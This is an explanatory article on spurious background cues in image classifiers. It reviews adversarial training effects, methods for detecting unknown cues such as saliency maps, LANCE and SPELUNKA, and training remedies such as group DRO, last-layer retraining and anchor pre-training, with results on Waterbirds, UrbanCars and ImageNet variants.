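Adversarial training has mostly not made classifiers less reliant on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues tried it on ImageNet-9 and found that it did not reduce the background gap. On ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 1.68% accuracy for an adversarially trained network, compared with 2.17% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The difference is only about 37 photographs and could have causes other than scenery, but it is not an improvement.

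Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), found that adversarial training can make a network relatively more sensitive to the background. This result comes from the noise tests mentioned earlier. If a_obj is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two, then

relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_obj) / (2 × the smaller of ā and 1 − ā)

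The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. For example, if accuracy is 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background, the gap is 0.2 and the largest possible gap is 0.6, so the value is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Dividing by the largest possible gap allows a fairer comparison between networks that tolerate noise to different degrees.

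Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values of any group tested, much lower than ordinary ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy on images with the background painted grey. Changing the size of the perturbations used in training had little effect.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, a later paper by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), offers an explanation. It shows that using scenery can protect a network from an attacker who can change an image only by a limited amount. A simplified version of the argument uses the weighted sum from earlier sections. In this version, antlers and nine forest features each have the value 1 in a typical deer photograph. The score is 1 whether a classifier puts a weight of 1 on the antlers alone or a weight of 0.1 on each of the ten features.

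Now let an attacker change the features by a total of ε, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). The most the attacker can take off the score is

ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … )

The damage is ε if the classifier uses only the antlers, but ε × √(10 × 0.01), or about 0.32ε, if it uses all ten features. Training against this kind of attack therefore rewards relying partly on the forest, which cuts the damage by about two thirds.

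The result changes if the attacker can alter every feature independently by up to ε (the ℓ∞ norm). The attacker can then lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights, which is ε in both cases, so spreading the weight doesn't help. Scenery helps only if its features are larger in scale. A forest feature with a value of 3 needs a weight of only 1/3 to produce the same score, so the attacker can lower that score by only ε/3.

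Tests on real networks roughly agree with this. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five sets of images, including ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. These networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, and the effect was stronger after training against ℓ2 changes than against ℓ∞ changes. The researchers argue that their results cast doubt on earlier claims that spurious correlations are the root of adversarial vulnerability, though they acknowledge that those claims may concern different features. A network can stop using faint pixel patterns and rely more on forests, because forests are much harder to change.

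More recent work suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that it depends on the strength of the misleading correlation and how easily each feature separates the classes. ℓ∞ changes can reduce reliance on a spurious feature when the correlation is moderate, or even when it is very strong if the object feature is easy to learn. If the spurious feature is easier to learn, strong ℓ∞ changes can instead increase reliance on it. These results come from theory and artificial data with two groups of features, not from photographs.

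How developers use the altered images may also matter. In tests by Li, Li and colleagues, EfficientNet-B7 scored 44.7% on ImageNet-A when trained with AdvProp, which adds the altered images to the training set as extra examples, and 38.1% without it. ImageNet-A contains many kinds of difficulty, so the gain doesn't show that the network relied less on scenery.

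## How can an unknown background cue be found?

Developers usually test a classifier on a held-out test set, a share of the collected photographs that they keep out of training. This test can't reveal a cue, such as the hummingbird feeders, that works as well in the test photographs as in the training ones.

A few photographs in which the cue fails barely lower a classifier's accuracy. ImageNet's standard test set has 50 photographs per class, so if 2% of deer photographs show no forest, about one of the 50 would lack it. Misclassifying that photograph lowers accuracy on the class by two percentage points, and the error looks like any other. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem, but it requires sorting the photographs by whether they show forest, which only someone who already suspects the forest would think to do.

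### The tanks and the huskies

In an often-told story about hidden cues, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network worked perfectly, but then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so it had only learned the weather. The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, traced versions of the story back to 1992 without finding a primary source. The versions contradict each other. In one, the network learned the time of day from the shadows, and in another it learned a difference in how a laboratory had developed two rolls of film. The blogger jefftk, in *Detecting Tanks*, quotes a version by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in which the photographs with tanks were taken on the sunny day.

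The story of the tank-detecting network probably began with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he describes a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier where a speaker presented a network that could detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin objected that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. His objection did not establish that the network had learned the weather. Gwern concludes that the original researchers had built their training set in a way that avoided the problem.

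In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, though people often retell this as an accident. The researchers wanted to test whether explanations would help people notice the flaw. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

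Ribeiro and colleagues then showed people ten of the classifier's predictions, including two errors, one on a wolf without snow and one on a husky in snow. More than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and slightly under half mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each photograph had led to the prediction, almost all of them named the snow, and far fewer trusted the classifier.

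The sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. Snow is an easy cue to guess, since nearly half of the participants thought of it before seeing any explanations. The explanations helped the others, but the experiment can't show whether they would help with a cue that nobody suspects.

### Do saliency maps help if the cue is unknown?

The explanations in the husky experiment were a kind of saliency map. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, hides parts of a photograph and records how the classifier's answer changes. Cluster-based concept importance, which Agarwal and colleagues applied to CounterAnimal, also blocks parts of the image. Other methods calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change a class's score.

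Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In each training set, they added an artificial cue to one class. The cue was a text tag like those hospitals put on X-rays, stripes, or a blurred background. To check that a classifier had learned the cue, they added it to images the classifier had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, they called the classifier flawed. If fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class, they called it normal.

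They then compared saliency maps with a similarity index that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table shows the range across four methods of making the maps, for classifiers trained with the tag:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed classifier on tagged images, compared with a map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal classifier on tagged images, compared with a map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
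| Flawed and normal classifiers on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that the maps mark the tag if the user has a tagged image to try. But the second row shows that they also tend to mark it when the classifier doesn't use it, so a user could get a false alarm. On the dog photographs, the two rows hardly differ.

The third row applies to a user who has no tagged images. A high value means that the flawed classifier's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the flaw, although most of the values are around 0.4 or lower, which they describe as weak similarity. The maps therefore did differ, but a user would have no normal classifier to compare with, and the difference wouldn't show what was wrong.

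All the saliency methods struggled to reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. This makes sense because a saliency map shows only locations in the image, and a blurred background occupies the same location as a sharp one. A forest is easier to notice than blur, but a user who sees a tree highlighted still has to suspect that the tree matters.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants knew about possible misleading cues and others didn't. The table gives the median ratings:

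| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a feature that the user names, such as stripes. Another method lists the training images that most influenced an answer. Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the flawed classifier. With a warning, only the concept scores did, but these require the user to name the cue first.

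The explanations were of some use, though. Among people who had no warning, saliency maps lowered the median rating of the flawed classifier from 4 to 3 and left the normal one at 4. A rating of 3 means people were undecided, which might be enough to make a careful developer investigate. The medians are also rather noisy, since people who had a warning but no explanation rated the flawed classifier higher than the normal one.

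Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a test with simple drawn shapes, even maps of pure noise scored above 0.96 on all three of Adebayo and colleagues' main measures. Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second program to tell from a single explanation whether the classifier behind it was flawed. For each artificial cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal classifiers, used 70 of each to train the program, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

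With saliency maps, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on another. On the second set, it was right at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the cue and came from a class without it, though people could see nothing suspicious in those maps.

So the maps contain information about an unknown cue, but this result doesn't give developers a way to find one. The program learned from 140 classifiers whose flaws Cardozo and colleagues already knew, then looked for the same flaw in others. A developer with a single deer classifier has no such collection. The images were also very simple, so the result may not apply to photographs.

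### Searching the features of each class

Neuhaus and colleagues searched ImageNet without suspecting any particular cue in advance. They split each class's score into components and showed a person what each component responds to. For every training photograph of a class, they multiplied each number in the embedding by its weight for that class to get that number's contribution to the score. They then subtracted the class average and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists of contributions vary most.

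Each direction, or component, is a mixture of numbers that tend to rise and fall together, much like the feature clusters described earlier. If v is a component and d is a photograph's difference from the class average, the component contributes

α = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_D) × (v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + v_Dd_D)

points to the score. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and a hummingbird photograph is 2 points above the class average on the first and 1 point above it on the second. The component (0.6, 0.8) contributes 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 points, and the other component, (0.8, −0.6), contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Together they account for the 3 points by which this photograph exceeds the average.

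The rest of the search has four steps:

1. For each of the 128 components that vary most, start with a plain grey image and change it to make the component's contribution as large as possible.
2. Keep the ten components whose generated images the classifier most confidently assigns to the class.
3. Show a person each generated image, the five training photographs in which the component contributes most, and saliency maps for all of them.
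4. Mark the component as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the object, the five photographs all show the same thing, and the maps mostly highlight areas off the object.

For "hummingbird", one generated image showed a bird feeder and no bird. The method needs an adversarially trained network, because the first step produces only meaningless noise with an ordinary one. Neuhaus and colleagues report that a person needed about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

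Singla and Feizi's approach examines single numbers in the embedding instead of mixtures of them. It found more spurious features across ImageNet (630 in 357 classes), but it used a looser test and missed the bird feeder. The five numbers that mattered most for "hummingbird" all responded to similar photographs.

To check that the features affect other classifiers too, Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet. They chose 100 features and used the components to rank about 9 million web photographs. For each feature, they kept 75 photographs that showed it without the object and that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class anyway. Like Dreyer and colleagues' spurious AUC, a network's score measures how well it separates these photographs from real examples of the class (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance):

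| Network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more classes, including some of the cues themselves, such as bird feeders and flags. A network that has learned "bird feeder" as a class should be less likely to label an empty feeder a hummingbird. The adversarially trained network scored only 0.630, but Neuhaus and colleagues had used it to rank the photographs and as one of the four classifiers, so the selection was biased against it. As with ImageNet-A, the scores don't measure how often such errors happen in practice.

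This search answers much of Adebayo and colleagues' objection, because the person doesn't need to think of the feeder in advance and the real photographs confirm that the feeder causes errors. But the person still has to recognise the cue in the generated image. The search can also miss a cue that is equally strong in every photograph of a class, because that cue would be part of the class average and produce no component of its own. Dreyer and colleagues also split embeddings into components in their study of CLIP, but they started from confident errors, so their method can miss cues that haven't yet caused one.

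### Changing one thing in the picture

A saliency map shows where a classifier's evidence may be, and editing the photograph tests whether that evidence affects the prediction. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of test. One model writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one element of the caption: its subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the style of the image. An image generator then edits the photograph to match. The classifier labels both versions, and the difference between its predictions shows how sensitive it is to the change. Automatic filters discard captions that change the correct label and images that don't match the new caption.

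Prabhu and colleagues used the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet, which have unusually strong background cues. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Photographs | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Regenerated without changes | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| One random word changed | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| One chosen element changed | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

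The control in the second row shows that passing a photograph through the generator does almost no harm by itself. It doesn't rule out damage from the edits, which alter the pictures much more. When 15 people checked 50 edited images, they found the original label still plausible 95% of the time. Wrong labels could therefore account for up to about 5 points of the drops, which range from 4.2 to 8.0 points, so the comparison between kinds of edit is more informative than the size of the drops. Background edits shifted the probability of the correct class most, but people also rated them the least successful, because the generator sometimes altered the wrong part of the image.

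The method also found cues that few people would think to test. When the generator turned the huskies in front of a dog sled into schnauzers, ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that few schnauzers pull sleds in the training photographs. Such images are probably rare in ordinary test sets too, so those would hardly reveal the problem. The team also grouped similar edits within each class and found that ResNet-50's predictions for "howler monkey" depended heavily on the colour of the background.

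The language model suggests the changes, so the user doesn't have to name a cue in advance. But the edits are limited to things the caption mentions and additions the model suggests, so they may miss a small hospital tag that the caption leaves out. The edits also keep the labelled object in the picture, so they can show whether the classifier needs a feeder to recognize a hummingbird, but not whether it would label an empty feeder "hummingbird". Prabhu and colleagues asked people to judge the edited images but didn't ask them to find a planted cue, so the method hasn't passed a test like Adebayo and colleagues'.

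### Comparing captions of the top-ranked images

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unexpected associations in models such as CLIP without any labels. Their method starts with a collection of images of one concept, such as deer, and a written query:

1. A captioning model describes every image.
2. A language model lists the objects, settings and descriptions in each caption, and the method merges terms with the same meaning.
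3. The model under test ranks the images by how well they match the query.
4. For each term, the method compares how often it occurs among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection.

If 40% of the deer images show a forest but 70% of those the model ranks highest for the query do, the model associates forests with the query. The method reports differences that are statistically significant and, in most of the paper's results, at least 5 percentage points.

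The captioning model may have biases of its own. Parent and colleagues show that these don't reverse the direction of the result on average, as long as the captions are better than chance. If the captions mention a forest in a share h of the images that contain one and a share f of those that don't, then

measured difference = (h − f) × true difference

In the example, if h is 80% and f is 10%, the captions mention forests in 38% of all images and 59% of the top-ranked ones. The measured difference is 21 points instead of 30, but has the right sign. This assumes that h and f are the same in both sets of images. If the captioning model also associates deer with forests, it might mention trees more readily in the images that the other model ranks highest.

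Chance also matters when the top-ranked group is small. With 2,000 images and 100 in the top group, Parent and colleagues' theorem guarantees the right direction with 95% probability only if the expected measured difference exceeds about 15 points. For smaller differences, the method relies on repeatedly resampling the images to estimate uncertainty.

Many of the findings concern people rather than backgrounds. For the query "person", the model AIMv2 favoured images of Asian women by 18.7 points and smiling faces by 12.3. Parent and colleagues repeated the test with a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 associations had the same direction. This suggests that most of them come from the models rather than from one collection.

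To test the method with a planted feature, Parent and colleagues turned half of a set of television photographs grey and used CLIP to search them for "expensive". None of the top 20 images were grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million times. The method correctly identified "black-and-white" as the strongest association. Saliency maps worked poorly on the blurred background, which, like greyness, has no shape of its own. A caption can name such a property, and one of the paper's example captions mentions a "blurry background".

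The test on Waterbirds is less convincing. The method extracted common terms such as "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from captions of the test images. This shows that the captions mention the backgrounds, but not that the method measured a link between the backgrounds and the birds.

Parent and colleagues also tested how well the terms predict which images a model ranks in its top 5%. With 16 terms, a separate program rated a random top image above a random other image 93% of the time on average, better than four earlier methods adapted for the task. But a high score doesn't mean that the associations are spurious. Images that show more of a deer's antlers, for example, should rank higher for "deer". Deer in forests might also rank higher only because they happen to be closer to the camera, which one could check by editing the background.

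### What each method needs and what it misses

| Method | Labels | Work for people | Access to the model | Cues it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | None | Inspecting individual images | Outputs for LIME, internal calculations for many others | Cues the user doesn't suspect, and properties such as blur |
| Neuhaus and colleagues' search | Class labels | About 45 seconds per class, plus a second check | Embeddings and weights | Cues that hardly vary within a class, or aren't enough to trigger it alone |
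| LANCE | Class labels | Checking edits and interpreting patterns | Outputs only | Cues that captions don't mention, and objects reported in empty scenes |
| SPELUNKA | None, but images of one concept | Judging whether an association is harmful | Scores for matching images to text | Cues that captions don't mention, or that are rare in the collection |

A cue that never varies is hard for most of these methods to find. If every deer image in a collection shows a forest, forests can't be more common among the top-ranked images than among the rest, so SPELUNKA won't report them. A saliency map may highlight the trees, but the user will have no picture of a deer without trees to compare. LANCE can create one if its generator, which also learned from photographs, can put a deer on a beach without changing the deer.

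## Can training be changed so that the background counts for less?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so rare exceptions such as waterbirds on land have little effect. Developers can make these exceptions count for more, or correct the classifier afterwards, without changing the training photographs. Almost all of these methods need some images in which the background misleads, such as deer on beaches. They differ in how many such images they need and in what someone has to know to find them.

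### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever group the classifier handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds to test the method, look for the network weights θ that solve

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on the training images of group g. If the loss is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other three groups, only an improvement on waterbirds on land lowers the maximum.

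In practice, the training procedure gives each group a weight, and the weights always add up to 1. One step works as follows:

1. Take a training image and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the network to lower the loss on this image, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

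Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25, the image has a loss of 2, and its group's weight is multiplied by e to the power of half the loss, or 2.72. After rescaling, that group has a weight of 0.475 and the others have 0.175 each. Real steps are much smaller. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

With the usual settings, group DRO often achieves little. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves almost nothing to reduce in the worst one. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, both ordinary training and group DRO reached 100% accuracy on the training images of every group. On test images, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with both methods.

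The researchers therefore made it harder for the network to fit every training image by raising the penalty on large weights from the usual 0.0001 to 1. With ordinary training, the network then failed to fit many of the exceptions, and its worst-group accuracy was 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, reached 97.5% and 84.6%. This fits the memorisation account, because a network that can't memorise the exceptions has to learn something about the birds or get the exceptions wrong. Stopping the training early had a similar effect, with worst-group accuracy on the test images of 6.7% for ordinary training and 86.0% for group DRO.

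Accuracy on small groups was still lower for new images than for training images. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. In a final comparison with more tuning, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training and 91.4% with group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

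### Rebalancing the groups

A much simpler method, drawing images from all four groups equally often, reached 88.0% in the same comparison. So most of group DRO's gain on Waterbirds comes from giving the rare groups more influence rather than from adjusting that influence during training.

Giving every group equal influence isn't always best, because some groups are harder to fit than others. On a language task with six groups, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with rebalancing and 77.7% with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues also show that for some models no fixed set of weights gives the group DRO solution.

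Another method is to discard images until all groups are the same size. In Waterbirds that leaves 56 per group, or 224 of the 4,795 images. Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method. The networks in these comparisons had already trained on ImageNet and could recognise many birds, which helps explain why so few images are enough.

All these methods require someone to record the background of every training image. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, tries to infer which images are the exceptions. It trains a first network briefly, then trains a second network that gives more weight to the training images the first one got wrong. If the first network learned the scenery before the birds, its mistakes will mostly be birds on the wrong background. Kirichenko and colleagues list the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%. It still needs group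 labels on a separate validation set, because the developer uses them to choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether the network has to be trained differently at all. Their method leaves the embedding alone and changes only how the last layer weighs it:

1. Train a network on all the images in the ordinary way, without any group labels.
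2. Discard the last layer.
3. Collect a small set of images in which every group is equally common, and compute their embeddings.
4. Fit a new last layer to these embeddings, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the fit ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights.

The penalty matters on Waterbirds because step 4 used about 500 images to set weights for 2,048 numbers. With the penalty, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% for group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Worst-group accuracy after retraining without the penalty was 87.7%. Retraining also helped when the original network was badly trained, in one case raising worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%.

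The balanced images came from the validation set, which the network hadn't trained on. A balanced selection from the training images gave 90.2%. Retraining more of the network didn't help either. Refitting the last two layers gave about the same result, and retraining every layer from scratch on the small balanced set gave 35.6%.

They also tried the method on ImageNet-9, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With a last layer fitted to the original photographs of the nine classes, the network correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds and 86% on random backgrounds. Refitting the last layer on images with random backgrounds improved both figures. It also improved accuracy on objects in front of paintings, even though the new training images contained no paintings. When half of the retraining images were originals, accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped only slightly. This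 version uses altered photographs, but only to refit the last layer.

### Had the network learned the object all along?

If changing only the last layer's weights is enough, the embedding must already contain the information about the bird, and the old last layer gave that information too little weight. In the horse and forest calculation, this would mean that the network detects the horse well but gives the forest more points.

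Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by showing birds on plain grey to networks trained on various versions of Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
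| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The second and third networks recognised the birds almost as well as the others once the scenery was gone. The researchers also reversed the task, training a network to name the background with the bird as the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the bird in the picture and 93.1% without it, so the effect isn't specific to backgrounds.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the last layer's weights, not in the features. That is convincing for Waterbirds, but much of the network's ability to recognize birds came from ImageNet. A network trained only on ImageNet, with a new last layer fitted to the balanced images, reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy. Without ImageNet pretraining, the network reached 6.9% before last-layer retraining and 53.9% after. Apparently, 4,795 training images are too few for a network to learn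 what birds look like. On the more than 160,000 celebrity photographs, retraining worked well even without ImageNet, raising worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

Successful retraining also doesn't prove that a network learned the object from the biased images. In one control, the researchers trained a network on handwritten digits alone and then fitted a new last layer to pictures with a digit above a coat or a dress. The network told the clothes apart 92.1% of the time, using features it had learned only from digits. When the lower half showed a car or a truck, this control reached only 61.4%, and a network trained on both halves did no better if the digit had always matched the label during training. In that case the network's features lacked the object cue, and retraining the last layer couldn't supply it.

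### Averaging the background away

Last-layer retraining needs images in which the background doesn't predict the class. Zaazou and Thomas make such images artificially, before training the network on the task. Their method, background-invariant anchor pre-training, builds on their experiment in which they averaged the embeddings of one object on many random scenes. The scenes add nearly the same thing to every object's average, so their contribution carries almost no information about the class.

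Zaazou and Thomas use the average as the object's anchor. They then paste the object onto new scenes and train the network so that each picture's embedding points in the same direction as the anchor. Finally, they freeze the network and fit an ordinary last layer on the biased photographs from the actual task.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a CLIP ViT-B/16 model, in percent. In the last column, the training images contain no exceptions at all:

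| Method | Background matches in 95% | Background matches in 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP with a new last layer | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| Further training of the whole network | 72.6 | 23.8 |
| Control trained on the same pasted images with class labels | 82.7 | 71.4 |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced images | 91.3 | – |
| Anchor pre-training | 92.1 | 91.8 |

The most informative comparison is with the control, which was trained on the same birds on the same random scenes, so the 20-point difference in the last column comes from the anchors and not from the extra images. With 95% matching, the new method and last-layer retraining are practically equal, as their results vary by about a point between runs. Results with SigLIP 2 were similar, at 93.2% for anchor pre-training and 92.2% for last-layer retraining.

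Zaazou and Thomas leave last-layer retraining out of the 100% test because it fails without any exceptions, but it needs them only in the balanced set used to refit the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues removed every exception from the images used to train the network, refitted the last layer on a balanced set, and still reached 89.9%. Anchor pre-training also uses exceptions, which it creates by pasting waterbirds onto land.

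The pasted images also closely resemble the test, since their birds and scenes come from the same two collections as those in Waterbirds. Tests on real photographs are therefore more important. For two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher than with the original networks, even though the training photographs had no exceptions. In a test with cars and trucks, again without exceptions, it was 30 points higher than with the original CLIP. The pre-training images had included cars but no trucks, so the network seems to have learned to discount scenery even for vehicles that weren't in those images.

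The anchors also keep the network useful for new images. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two arbitrary directions, one per class, the network still reached 90.2% on pasted images like those it had trained on, but worst-group accuracy on a real-world test fell to 11.7%.

The method needs outlines of only a small number of objects. With 50 birds pasted onto enough different scenes, the result was within 3 points of the result with about 5,000 birds. Using rough rectangles instead of outlines lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%. The method can't help if the misleading cue is part of the object, and it reduces the network's ability to recognise scenery, which some other task might need.

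### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Waterbirds has only one misleading cue, so it is an easy test for methods that are told what the cue is. UrbanCars has two, the scene and an extra object beside the car. Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on UrbanCars to ignore the scene often relied more on the extra object. They call this a "Whac-A-Mole dilemma", after the game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

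The table shows how many points accuracy falls below its ordinary level when a cue is unusual. A negative number means that accuracy rises. The last column is calculated from the other figures, and gives the average accuracy when all four combinations of usual and unusual cues are equally common:

| Method | Labels used | Ordinary accuracy | Unusual scene | Unusual object | Both unusual | Average, equal mix |
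|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Scene, for tuning only | 97.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 | 75 |
| Group DRO | Scene | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 | 75 |
| Equal-sized groups | Scene | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 75 |
| Last-layer retraining | Scene | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 | 77 |
| Group DRO | Scene and object | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 84 |
| Equal-sized groups | Scene and object | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 68 |
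| Last-layer retraining | Scene and object | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 | 74 |

With labels for the scene only, group DRO cut the drop for an unusual scene from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but raised the drop for an unusual object from 11.3 to 26.9. The average in the last column didn't change, so group DRO mostly moved errors from one kind of picture to another. With labels for the object only, the reverse happened, and the drop for an unusual scene rose from 15.4 to 31.4 points.

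This happens because Group DRO reduces errors in the groups it is given. If those groups are defined without regard to the fire hydrant, relying on the hydrant still gives the right answer for 95% of the cars in each group. When the network can no longer use the alley, training therefore favors using the hydrant more. Last-layer retraining had a much smaller version of the same side effect, perhaps because it changes less of the network.

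When methods were given labels for both cues, none made the classifier rely more on either, but the results were mixed. Making all eight groups the same size leaves about 1% of the training images. The resulting classifier had small accuracy gaps mainly because its accuracy was low throughout, and its average accuracy was below that of ordinary training. Last-layer retraining still lost 45 points when both cues were unusual, so the last layer's weights can't be the whole problem on UrbanCars.

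Just Train Twice also had trouble, because networks learn the two cues at different times. After one pass through the training images, the first network's answers matched the scene in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were around 71%. Using the mistakes from the first pass reduced the drop for an unusual scene to 8.1 points but raised the drop for an unusual object to 13.3. Using the mistakes from the second pass had the opposite effect, with drops of 23.3 points for an unusual scene and 5.3 for an unusual object. A developer who doesn't know about both cues cannot tell which setting is better.

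The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues report that training a last layer with varied backgrounds increased reliance on the watermark found on many photographs of cartons. Adding a watermark to test photographs of cartons raised accuracy on that class by 36 points after this training, compared with 30 before. But the class has only 50 test photographs, so the difference is three photographs. Across all 1,000 classes, the watermark lowered accuracy slightly less than before.

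Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, such as swapped scenes or swapped objects, plus one for unaltered images. Another layer estimates which alteration a new image resembles and combines the answers accordingly. On UrbanCars, ordinary accuracy was 96.7%, and it fell by 2.1 points for an unusual scene, 2.7 for an unusual object and 5.9 for both. The method needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to name every cue in advance and find a way to alter it. The test also used the same cues as the training.

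Later work has not settled the objection, because each test of anchor pre-training contains only one planted cue, the background. Pasting an object onto random scenes removes everything that originally surrounded it, so the method might reduce the classifier's reliance on a fire hydrant as well as on the alley, but only an experiment with two planted cues could confirm that.

### What someone has to know in advance

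| Method | What it needs | Can it work if the training images contain no exceptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO and rebalancing | The group of every training image | No, since the rare groups are empty |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels on validation images | No, since the first network's mistakes can't reveal exceptions that aren't there |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set of images with balanced groups | Yes, if the balanced set comes from elsewhere and the network has learned the object |
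| Anchor pre-training | Outlines of similar objects, and varied scenes | Yes, 91.8% on Waterbirds |
| Last Layer Ensemble | The kind of each cue, and a way to alter it | Probably, since it makes its own exceptions |

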